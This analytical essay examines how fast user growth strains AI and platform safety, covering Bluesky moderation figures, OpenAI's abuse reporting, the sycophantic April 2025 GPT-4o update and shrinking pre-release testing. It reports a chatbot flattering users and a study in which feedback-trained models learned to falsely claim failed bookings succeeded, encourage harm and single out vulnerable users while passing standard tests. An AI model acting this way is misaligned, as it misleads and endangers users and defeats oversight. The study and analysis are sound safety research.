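In 2023, Bluesky (2024) received 358,165 reports, and a person reviewed every one. Rodericks (2025), in *Bluesky 2024 Moderation Report*, gives 6.48 million reports for 2024, a year in which the service grew from 2.89 million to 25.94 million users. It had 41.41 million by the end of 2025 and received 9.97 million reports that year, according to Global Dating Insights' *Bluesky publishes first transparency report for 2025*. Dividing each year's reports by the number of users at the end of the year gives:

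- 2023: 358,165 ÷ 2.89 million = 0.124 reports per user
- 2024: 6.48 million ÷ 25.94 million = 0.250 reports per user
- 2025: 9.97 million ÷ 41.41 million = 0.241 reports per user

Bluesky's reports per user rose by about 80 percent in 2024, the year it opened to the public, and fell by a third in 2025. The rate was about 0.25 in 2023 (if the service began that year with almost no users), 0.45 in 2024 and 0.30 in 2025. These figures divide each year's reports by the average of the user totals at the start and end of the year. Dividing by the year-end total instead shows the rate doubling and then falling slightly, but it understates the rate when a service is growing fast, because someone who joined in December had only a few weeks to report anything.

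A single number can express how work responds to growth. If work is proportional to the number of users raised to the power b, then

b = ln(growth factor of work) / ln(growth factor of users).

Moderation work grows in proportion to users when b is 1, faster when b is above 1, and more slowly when b is below 1. Based on average users, b was about 1.3 from 2023 to 2024 and about 0.5 from 2024 to 2025. It fell from above 1 to below 1 within two years at the same company, with largely the same product, so a fixed law relating moderation work to users is unlikely.

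Rodericks writes that the proportion of users who filed reports "held fairly stable", at 5.6 percent in 2023 and 4.57 percent in 2024, but the first figure is a share of active users and the second a share of all users. As a share of all users at the end of each year, the proportion rose from 2.7 percent in 2023 to 4.6 percent in 2024. It fell to 3.0 percent in 2025, but those who reported filed about eight reports each, up from five in 2024.

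Reports per user can rise even if users behave no worse. Strangers may report each other more readily than people who joined through friends' invitations do, and some people report posts merely because they disagree with them, but someone still has to handle every report.

### When Bluesky's queue backed up

After Bluesky opened to the public, its moderators still handled most reports within 40 minutes until late August 2024, when large numbers of Brazilians joined because a court in their country had blocked X, formerly Twitter. Reports rose to as many as 50,000 a day, nearly three times the average for the year, and the company had its first backlog of 2024. The court's decision had nothing to do with how well Bluesky moderated its service, so the surge is close to a natural experiment and good evidence that a sudden influx of users can slow review.

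Bluesky had roughly 100 moderators by January 2025, after hiring more. If each worked five eight-hour shifts a week, about 71 were on duty on any given day. At 50,000 reports a day, each would have had to decide about 700, or one every 41 seconds. Moderators save time when several reports concern the same post, but the team was smaller the previous August and needed people who could read Portuguese.

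Bluesky responded by enlarging its Portuguese-language team, hiring through an outside contractor for the first time, and automating more of the work. By December, software could process some reports of impersonation within seconds, though it produced some false positives. People still reviewed all appeals, and part of the backlog moved from reports to appeals, with appeals against labels still facing delays in January 2025.

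Some of the most serious work grew far faster than the total. In 2023, Bluesky confirmed two cases of child sexual abuse material that it had to report to the authorities. It submitted 1,154 such reports in 2024, although its users had increased only ninefold. Better detection may account for part of the rise, but Rodericks also describes new kinds of abuse, such as accounts that advertised material stored elsewhere. Confirmed copyright cases also rose, from four in the first half of 2024 to 160 in September alone, as professional copyright firms began to search the site. Organised offenders and professional complainants may ignore a small service until it is large enough to be worth their time, in which case extrapolating from its early years would underestimate its later moderation work.

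Automatic labelling coped better with the volume. Bluesky applied 5.5 million labels in 2024, and the most common kinds of label applied by people totalled only about 105,000. In June 2024 the company judged its system for labelling images and videos to be 99.9 percent accurate. At that rate, the system would have made about 39,000 mistakes on the 38.6 million images and videos that users posted in November. This estimate assumes that accuracy stayed the same when users from new countries arrived.

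Reports per user fell in 2025. Bluesky began to hide toxic replies from strangers behind an extra click, and measured a drop of about 79 percent in daily reports of anti-social behaviour. *2025 Transparency Report Overview* (Rodericks, 2026) attributes the drop to product design rather than bans or deletions. That is plausible, but the people writing the hidden replies may have been as abusive as ever. Fewer people saw the replies, which reduces the harm, but fewer people could then report them, so the count would fall even if the replies still upset those who opened them.

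The filter can't explain all the improvement. Reports per 1,000 monthly active users fell by 50.9 percent between January and December 2025, according to Global Dating Insights. Anti-social behaviour made up about 27 percent of reports in 2024, so a 79 percent cut in that category would lower the total by about 21 percent. Better spam detection probably contributed, since reports of misleading content also fell during the year.

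A chatbot has no replies from strangers to hide, and its users rarely report their own violations, so an AI company's moderation work depends mostly on what its own software is set to detect. Its moderation counts are therefore even more sensitive to changes in detection than Bluesky's.

### Child-exploitation reports from OpenAI

American companies that find apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a clearing house for such cases. OpenAI publishes its totals every six months. It sent 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, a 79-fold increase. ChatGPT's weekly users roughly quadrupled over about the same period.

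Part of the increase comes from how OpenAI grouped its reports. The earlier 947 reports covered 3,252 pieces of content, or more than three each, while the later 75,027 covered 74,559 pieces, or about one each. The number of reports rose about 79-fold, but the amount of content rose 23-fold. The remaining factor of about 3.5 comes from the change in reports per piece of content, so comparing the two report totals would greatly overstate the growth in abuse.

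A 23-fold rise still far exceeds the growth in users. OpenAI attributed the increase partly to new features that let people upload images, and also to the product's popularity and investment in its capacity to review cases. Each upload feature gives offenders another way to misuse the product, but also gives the company images to check against lists of known ones. OpenAI also uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organisation, and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. If better tools let the company catch 60 percent of abuse material instead of 10 percent, the count would rise sixfold even if users' behaviour did not change.

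If new features explain the rise in the published figure, harm has really increased, for reasons that have more to do with product decisions than with user numbers. Better detection would instead mean that a safeguard had improved, even though the figure looked worse. OpenAI could separate the two by publishing the number of matches against an unchanged list of known images, divided by the number of uploads. *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, dated 16 November 2026, announced another OpenAI detection tool, which could push future counts up again.

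### An estimate of distress

OpenAI's October 2025 work on sensitive conversations also included an estimate that 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to

0.0007 × 800 million = 560,000 people a week.

The number is based on signs in conversations, not diagnoses. Because these signs are so rare, small detection errors can change the estimate a lot. If the method wrongly flagged just five healthy users in every 10,000, about 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. Missed cases would instead make the estimate too low. A single estimate also can't show whether the share rose or fell as ChatGPT grew.

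Human review can't be the main safeguard for this kind of harm. If a trained person spent ten minutes a week on each of these users, the work would take about 93,000 hours a week, or more than 2,300 full-time reviewers, not counting the review of conversations about suicide, fraud or violence. OpenAI instead relies mainly on training its models and on its router.

User distress creates no review work until a company looks for it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that in early 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Its reviewers' case log from that time would have contained little trace of the problem, however large it was.

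### The people who read flagged chats

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) describes "a small team" of human reviewers who read the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others and can ban their accounts. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a further stage in which reviewers refer a limited number of cases for closer investigation.

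The Pulitzer Center, a non-profit that funds journalism, supported an investigation titled *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*. The center's summary describes "a tiny group" that has to go through millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing material. The queue model predicts this backlog when a team's intake outgrows its capacity. The title also suggests delay, which matters most when someone is in danger.

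A moderation team's falling behind is only limited evidence that user growth was the cause. A team can also fall behind because it was too small from the start, because a new filter flags more conversations, or because managers widened the range of harms it covers. Monthly figures for flagged conversations, reviewers and waiting times would distinguish these causes. OpenAI's two descriptions of its review process include none of these figures.

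Far more people read ChatGPT conversations to improve the chatbot's answers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors for this work. They read a real user's prompt, summarise what the person wants, then rate and criticise several possible replies. They are told to escalate anything that raises a safety concern, but finding dangerous users isn't their job, and they don't see usernames.

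Estimates of how much review OpenAI can do shouldn't count these contractors as part of the safety team. Growth also affects the two jobs differently. A company can judge the quality of a model's answers from a sample, and 10,000 well-chosen conversations are nearly as informative about a billion conversations as about a hundred million. But finding a person who is planning an attack requires searching every conversation, so that work grows with usage.

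### The account in Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, a mass shooting took place in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned a ChatGPT account belonging to the attacker in June 2025, after its systems flagged it for violent content. Staff considered telling the Canadian police but concluded that the case did not meet the company's threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others.

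The filter worked, people read the case, and the company closed the account months before the attack, so a backlog doesn't explain this failure. A larger team applying the same rule would probably have made the same decision. No one can know whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting.

OpenAI later loosened its criteria for notifying the police. It still notifies them when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk, but now describes the criteria as flexible, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

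The new rule should catch some cases that the old one would have missed, but it will also lead the company to report more harmless people to the police. Suppose, for illustration, that a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content and that one of the account holders later attacks someone. If the company reported every banned account, 9,999 of the reports would be about people who were never going to attack anyone. These needless reports would increase with the number of users, as a filter's false alarms do. The main backlog might then be with the police, where the company couldn't reduce it by hiring more staff.

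### Legal duties that begin at a user count

Some laws tie a company's duties to its number of users, on the reasoning that the same fault does more damage when it reaches more people. The European Union's Digital Services Act can require online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, to assess the risks that their services pose to society, take steps to reduce those risks and pay for independent audits.

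A service that crosses the threshold takes on these duties only after the European Commission designates it, and it then has four months to comply. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 41 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to March 2025, just below the threshold. The average in its next report, for the six months to September, was about 120 million, well over twice the threshold. In early 2026 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate ChatGPT.

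China's internet regulator proposed much lower thresholds in December 2025, in draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities and form emotional bonds with users. A provider would have to carry out a security assessment when it launches such a service and when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. An assessment at launch has the advantage of coming before any surge in users.

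Both sets of thresholds depend on how many users a product has, not how quickly it gained them. A service that takes five years to reach 45 million users in the EU has had time to build up its review teams, while one that gets there in six months may still be training its first reviewers. A rule that also applied when a product's users doubled within six months would cover the faster-growing service sooner, when its safeguards are likely to be under the most strain.

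## Inside OpenAI as ChatGPT grew

Outsiders rarely see how an AI company's staff decide how much testing is enough, but OpenAI's decisions are partly documented. The company published two accounts of an update that went wrong in April 2025. That November, the New York Times published an investigation, which Khaleej Times reprinted, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs, so neither group was neutral. Still, the employees and the company agree on most of what happened.

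### A new measure of success

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit staffed by machine learning experts who cared deeply about safety. When ChatGPT succeeded, the company was unprepared to sell a consumer product to millions of people. It quickly hired thousands of employees, many from technology giants whose products keep users looking at a screen. Harrison and Carroll's simulations assume that new employees have absorbed little of a firm's culture. Many of OpenAI's recruits also brought a culture with them, and some arrived in senior posts. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a Wall Street Journal report on the resulting tensions, in which Fidji Simo, a former Meta executive who leads OpenAI's product work, pushed for more resources for ChatGPT while researchers gave priority to more advanced AI.

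The decision that mattered most for the later update was to measure how often people used ChatGPT, and the hiring wave can't explain it. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, joined in the summer of 2022, several months before its release, to help develop products that would make money. In early 2023 OpenAI contracted an audience measurement company to track use of the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Turley told the New York Times that the tracking was controversial. Until then, staff had cared whether a demonstration impressed people, and he recalled colleagues asking, "Why would it matter if people use the thing or not?" By April 2025, the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

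An OpenAI spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the measure by saying that people return to a product they find useful. That is often true, but counting return visits doesn't separate satisfied users from those who can't stop. In autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. The finding doesn't show that heavy use harmed anyone, since unhappy people may simply use ChatGPT more, but either way a company that measures success by daily return visits will count many of its worst-off users as successes.

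Some staff had worried about dependence before ChatGPT existed. In 2020, employees argued over Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to provide artificial friends. Many users fell in love with them. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, thought this was too risky, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika later stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that adults would be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT.

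OpenAI's norms had clearly changed, but some staff already held the permissive view in 2020, so growth did not create it. At most, growth helped the view's supporters prevail. Jan Leike, a former head of alignment (the work of making AI systems behave as intended) who left in 2024, complained that safety culture had by then taken a back seat to "shiny products", according to Windows Central.

### The April 2025 update

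GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024, and OpenAI had already made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For the next one, engineers built many candidate versions with slightly different recipes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company chose among such candidates.

Staff first ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. A handful of candidate versions scored well enough to be A/B tested with a small number of users. The winner was a version that staff called HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees who spoke to the Times.

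HH then went to the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone and judges new versions by talking to them. The team felt that HH did too much to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy, meaning a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests.

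OpenAI describes a vaguer warning than the employees do. It says that hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but that some were more concerned about tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. In both accounts, OpenAI overrode the concerns and released HH because users in the trial liked it. OpenAI has since said this was "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses and praising absurd business plans, such as a café for soggy cereal. Late on Sunday, OpenAI limited the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full reversal, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT's huge audience helped expose the fault, because so many users encountered it that public complaints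 appeared within days and nobody had to find it in a review queue.

The reversal brought back another flawed version, GG, from late March. Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and these included GG. OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company described GG as "more balanced", which may well be fair in comparison with HH, but HH is a low standard. GPT-4o remained the default model until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August.

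HH was therefore public for less than a week and can account for little of the harm that people attribute to ChatGPT in 2025. Altman had already received a wave of strange emails in March from people who believed the chatbot was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Cases collected by reporters can't show how common such harm is, or how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway. OpenAI maintains that AI's causal role is still unclear.

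### How users' votes became a training goal

OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already had a rule against flattery. Fortune pointed out that HH conflicted with the Model Spec. The rule failed because OpenAI trained the model towards something else.

In the last stage of training, a model answers many prompts. Each answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

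Invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' votes, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the share of the total score that comes from votes, then

honest answer's lead = 0.2(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.2 − 0.6w.

With no weight on votes, the honest answer scores 0.2 higher than the flattering one. With a quarter of the weight on votes, its lead falls to 0.05. Once votes make up more than a third of the weight, the flattering answer scores higher and training begins to favour it. The change can look harmless until it passes that point. Several changes can also combine to reverse the result. If votes have a quarter of the weight, two other changes that each favour flattery by 0.03 would reverse it together, though neither would alone. This fits OpenAI's account that the new signal, a better memory of past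 conversations and fresher data had each looked beneficial on their own.

OpenAI had trained HH partly to win users' votes, then judged it in the A/B test partly by whether it won them. The good result was therefore weak evidence that HH was a better product.

The A/B test was also a poor way to detect rare harm. Suppose that 100,000 people try a new version and it badly harms ten of them. Even if all ten voted against it, the approval rate would fall by only 0.01 percentage points, which a slightly friendlier tone would easily offset. Some of those harmed would probably vote for it, such as users whom the chatbot had convinced that they were geniuses.

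OpenAI had trained models on user feedback before the April update, which makes it harder to call all this a single training mistake. According to the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI had from the start trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Staff called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions that relied on it heavily were hardly better at science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors vote between anonymous models. One person who worked on the model described a "wow" increase in use. Engineers kept relying on the method although some staff had warned that too much of it could make the model unsafe.

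### Testing the mechanism

Six months before the April update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what happens when developers train a chatbot on users' votes. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, played by other language models, who gave a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those votes and repeated the process until its ratings stopped rising.

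The researchers set up four kinds of conversation: therapy, advice about risky choices, political questions and travel bookings. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all of them. In the therapy setting, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted approval for it. In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

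The researchers then made only 2 percent of the therapy users vulnerable, meaning those users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Two percent of 500 million weekly users would be ten million people.

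Mixing in safety training improved the test scores but had little effect on the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot then learned to stop lying and instead talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

These results show that the mechanism can work, but not how strongly it worked at OpenAI. Williams and colleagues simulated all their users, admit that some of the votes were unrealistic, and trained mainly on votes, whereas OpenAI combined votes with other signals. The experiment also produced the fault without any growth in users.

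Growth might still make the fault worse, in a way the researchers did not test. A vulnerable group of one user in 10,000 casts about ten of every 100,000 votes, probably too few for a model to learn how to exploit them. Out of 100 million votes, the same group casts 10,000. The model behind a product with a very large audience may therefore learn to target groups that would barely appear in a small product's data.

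Real people reward flattery, at least in short trials. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people each spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or questioned their behaviour. The figures below compare average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

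| After talking to the flattering chatbot | Difference from the other chatbot |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 10% lower |
| Rating of the answers' quality | 9% higher |
| Willingness to use the chatbot again | 13% higher |

One kind of answer thus made people more self-righteous and improved both results that OpenAI's A/B test measured. The effects varied little with people's personality or background, so they aren't limited to a vulnerable minority.

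The trial measured intentions after a single conversation, and people who say they would return don't always do so. It also compared flattery with disapproval and included no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may reflect a dislike of criticism. The size of the effect on a company's daily user count is therefore unknown, but its direction matches what OpenAI's employees reported for HH.

### Watching for other dangers

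OpenAI had researchers studying emotional reliance before the April update, but their work wasn't part of the release approval process, and no test in that process tracked sycophancy. After launch, its investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for distress. The company could estimate how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania only after it started looking for distress.

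OpenAI was still working on its own tests for sycophancy in April 2025, even though the risk was already known. A researcher had described it in 2021, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, before releasing a chatbot to the public.

OpenAI may have had a detector for excessive validation that nobody was using. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, describes how ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman, over 300 hours of conversation that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, studied the whole exchange. He concluded that the company had classifiers that could detect ChatGPT over-validating Brooks, but that their output was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Brooks also wrote to the support team several times about the harm to his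 mental health, and mostly received generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings.

Growth explains the second failure better than the first. Support requests increase with the number of users, and an overloaded team will send more standard replies. Connecting a classifier to an alert takes about the same engineering work for a million users as for 500 million, so a company that leaves it unconnected has probably given the work low priority. This is a single case, examined by a critic who had left the company. OpenAI replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

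### Code Orange

In spring 2025, OpenAI declared sycophancy a "code orange", an internal emergency ranked below "code red", and put more resources into the problem, according to the Wall Street Journal. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the child-safety organisation Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

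Many users found the new model cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The pressure to do so came from existing users who had grown attached to ChatGPT, not from a surge of newcomers.

In October, Turley declared another code orange, this time about growth. In a message to all employees, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set goals, including a 5 percent increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

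The goal of a 5 percent rise in about ten weeks was modest by ChatGPT's standards. It amounts to less than 30 percent a year, while weekly users had risen 60 percent in the six months before October. Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's usage had been flat since the summer, while Gemini grew from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. ChatGPT's official weekly total rose from 700 million to 800 million in that period, so Platformer was presumably describing another measure, such as daily use. It also reports that making the model less sycophantic had reduced engagement. The article's author, who discloses that his partner works at Anthropic, concludes that arguments inside OpenAI were increasingly being settled in favor of growth.

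Altman then declared a code red in early December. He paused side projects and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the same kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Executives also overruled some employees who wanted to delay the next model, GPT-5.2, to improve it. The Journal's report doesn't indicate that those employees had found the model unsafe, so the decision to overrule them is weaker evidence about safety norms than the decision to release HH.

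OpenAI disputes that it was trading safety for usage. It told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances feedback with expert review and extensive testing. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told a conference that the code red was a push for faster improvement in the company's areas of focus, according to Fortune (2025). GPT-5.2's published safety results support the company's case, showing better responses to prompts about suicide, self-harm and mental health, although OpenAI ran those tests itself.

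### How long outsiders get to test

Pressure to grow could also shorten pre-release testing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to assess OpenAI's models. Its report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts this with the six months of testing for GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automated tests had saved time.

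Published documents allow a partial check. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the testing times that companies and outside evaluators have disclosed. An AI model did most of the research and miclchen checked only some of it, so individual entries may be wrong.

| OpenAI model | Release | Disclosed outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|
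| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Recruitment of testers began about 7 months earlier |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About 2.5 months, inferred from dates |
| o1-preview and o1-mini | September 2024 | 6 and 12 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 15 days or 3 weeks, depending on the document |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 8 days |

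The table supports the claim of a large drop in testing time since GPT-4, but the drop came in the summer of 2024 and wasn't followed by a steady decline. Between February and August 2025, the disclosed time rose from one week to three, while ChatGPT's weekly users climbed to 700 million. METR, a non-profit evaluator, had two or three weeks to test o3, which is longer than the "days" in the newspaper report, though other testers may have had less time. The last entry doesn't show that testing became shorter again, because it comes from a different organisation, SecureBio, which tested only for biological risks.

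Rivals with smaller audiences gave outside evaluators as little time or less. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of that model because developing the right experiments would have taken much longer. Anthropic's chatbot had far fewer users than ChatGPT, so a race to release models explains the short windows better than user numbers do. A European code of practice from July 2025 suggests at least 20 business days for most kinds of evaluation. Of the OpenAI models released since o1, only GPT-5 came close to that, with METR receiving a first version four weeks before release.

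These testers would not have caught the fault in HH even with more time, because they were looking for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to act without human help or to assist in making biological weapons. OpenAI needed a test that it had not yet built, and a commitment to act on the result.

### Blocking a launch

After the April update, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before release. In its first account of the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

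The promise was tested in September 2026, when OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The company had commercial reasons to go ahead. It had missed its goal of a billion users by early 2026, and US media blamed growing competition, according to the news agency AFP. By August it had more than a billion users, so a very large audience does not by itself prevent a company from stopping a launch.

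The two decisions aren't fully comparable, because in April 2025 the measurements looked good and staff had only an impression they couldn't measure, whereas in 2026 the model failed formal tests. The cancellation shows that a failed behaviour test can now stop a release, but it doesn't show that a tester's unease would be enough to stop one.

OpenAI now runs more kinds of safety tests. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), its safety documentation for two models that the company updated in October, includes a mental health benchmark, simulated conversations with difficult users and a check on cases that real users had flagged. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how, in November, the company had four outside organisations work inside it to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems.

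### How much growth explains

A training error is enough to explain why HH flattered people. Williams and colleagues produced a worse fault without any user growth, and Cheng and colleagues found that all 11 models they tested, from companies with very different audiences, tended to endorse users' behaviour more than people did. But a training error doesn't explain why OpenAI released HH despite its own testers' doubts, or why it kept GG.

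Those decisions reflect how much the company valued measures of use, which revenue and competition explain better than fast growth does. Before ChatGPT had any users, Turley's job was already to build products that made money. OpenAI later signed infrastructure deals worth up to $1.4 trillion, which it can pay for only if its business keeps expanding. The pressure did not ease when growth slowed, as it should have if rapid growth itself wore down safety norms. The code orange about growth and the code red both came when OpenAI feared that rivals were overtaking it.

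Growth did contribute in at least two ways. It gave OpenAI an enormous number of votes and comparisons to train on, and it meant that a faulty update reached about 500 million people in a weekend and so caused more harm.

A third possible factor is a change in what people asked. OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. Its tests had not kept up with how people used the product. New users may have brought this change, but existing users may also have changed their habits. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the product more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. If changing habits among existing users are the main reason, the same problem would have arisen even if ChatGPT's audience had stopped growing.

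OpenAI could settle part of this by comparing how often users who joined in 2023 and users who joined in early 2025 sought personal advice in the same month. Its norms are harder to measure, because someone would have to record, for each update since 2022, whether testers objected, what they objected to and whether the company delayed the update. The outside assessors' protocols provide for discussions with employees, so the assessors may be able to ask about this.

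## Other products that grew suddenly

OpenAI's troubles could be peculiar to OpenAI, so this section looks at other products whose use shot up within weeks. Use of the video-calling service Zoom surged in early 2020, when the Covid-19 pandemic sent people home. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek took off in January 2025. Around New Year 2026, people rushed to use the image editor in Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. OpenClaw, a free AI agent that people run on their own computers and extend with add-ons, took off a few weeks later.

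All four products had serious failures. Growth can't have caused faults that existed before the surge, though it may have exposed them or made them more damaging.

| | Zoom | DeepSeek | Grok's image editor | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | From 10 million to over 200 million daily meeting participants in three months | Top of Apple's US chart of free apps in late January 2025 | From 311,762 images in nine days to 4.4 million in the next nine | From about 1,000 to over 21,000 exposed installations in under a week |
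| Safeguards at the start | Customers' own IT staff; weaker encryption than advertised | No password on one database | Few limits on sexual images; filters that recognised only known abuse images | Little vetting of add-ons; users secured their own installations |
| What failed | Strangers disrupted meetings; security claims proved false | Outsiders could read chats and secret keys | Grok posted millions of sexualised images | Criminals published hundreds of harmful add-ons |
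| Time to correct | Three weeks to announce better encryption; six months to preview end-to-end encryption | Prompt once reported; earlier exposure unknown | Just over a week to the first limit; still incomplete months later | Screening followed reports in February; some harmful add-ons still got through |
| Changes | 90-day halt on new features; outside security assessments for 20 years | Company closed the database | Paying users only, then a ban on revealing edits of real people | Automatic scanning of add-ons |

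### Zoom's old faults and new users

Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, wrote in an open letter of 1 April 2020 that Zoom had grown from 10 million participants in December to more than 200 million in March. That means it doubled about every three weeks, while ChatGPT took about nine months to double in 2025. The count overstates the number of people, because someone who joins three meetings in a day counts three times, but the growth was still very fast.

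By then Zoom was trying to calm fears about privacy and "Zoombombing", strangers joining and disrupting meetings, according to Reuters' *Zoom pulls in more than 200 million daily video users* (2020). Yuan said Zoom had built its product mainly for large institutions with full IT support. Those IT departments had been one of Zoom's safeguards. More than 90,000 schools had since taken up its offer of help, and many of their teachers presumably had nobody to set up their meetings securely.

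Growth helped create this fault by changing who used the product. If the schools had joined over five years, the first few hundred would still have had trouble, but Zoom would have had time to notice and change the product before the rest joined. An AI company could make a similar mistake by testing a tool on professionals who check its answers and then giving it to people who don't.

Zoom's encryption problems were much older. In *Zoom Video Communications, Inc.; Analysis to Aid Public Comment* (2020), the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, alleged that Zoom had made false claims about its encryption since at least June 2016. Zoom advertised end-to-end encryption, which only the people in a meeting can decode, but kept keys on its servers that could have let it see the content. It also encrypted meetings with a 128-bit key while claiming to use a 256-bit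 one.

Another allegation was that a July 2018 update secretly installed a small web server on users' Macs. The server bypassed a security prompt in Apple's browser to save users a click, and it stayed on their computers after they deleted Zoom. Apple removed it in July 2019, months before the pandemic. The settlement is therefore poor evidence that growth weakened Zoom's security, although the false claims about encryption misled far more people once Zoom had grown.

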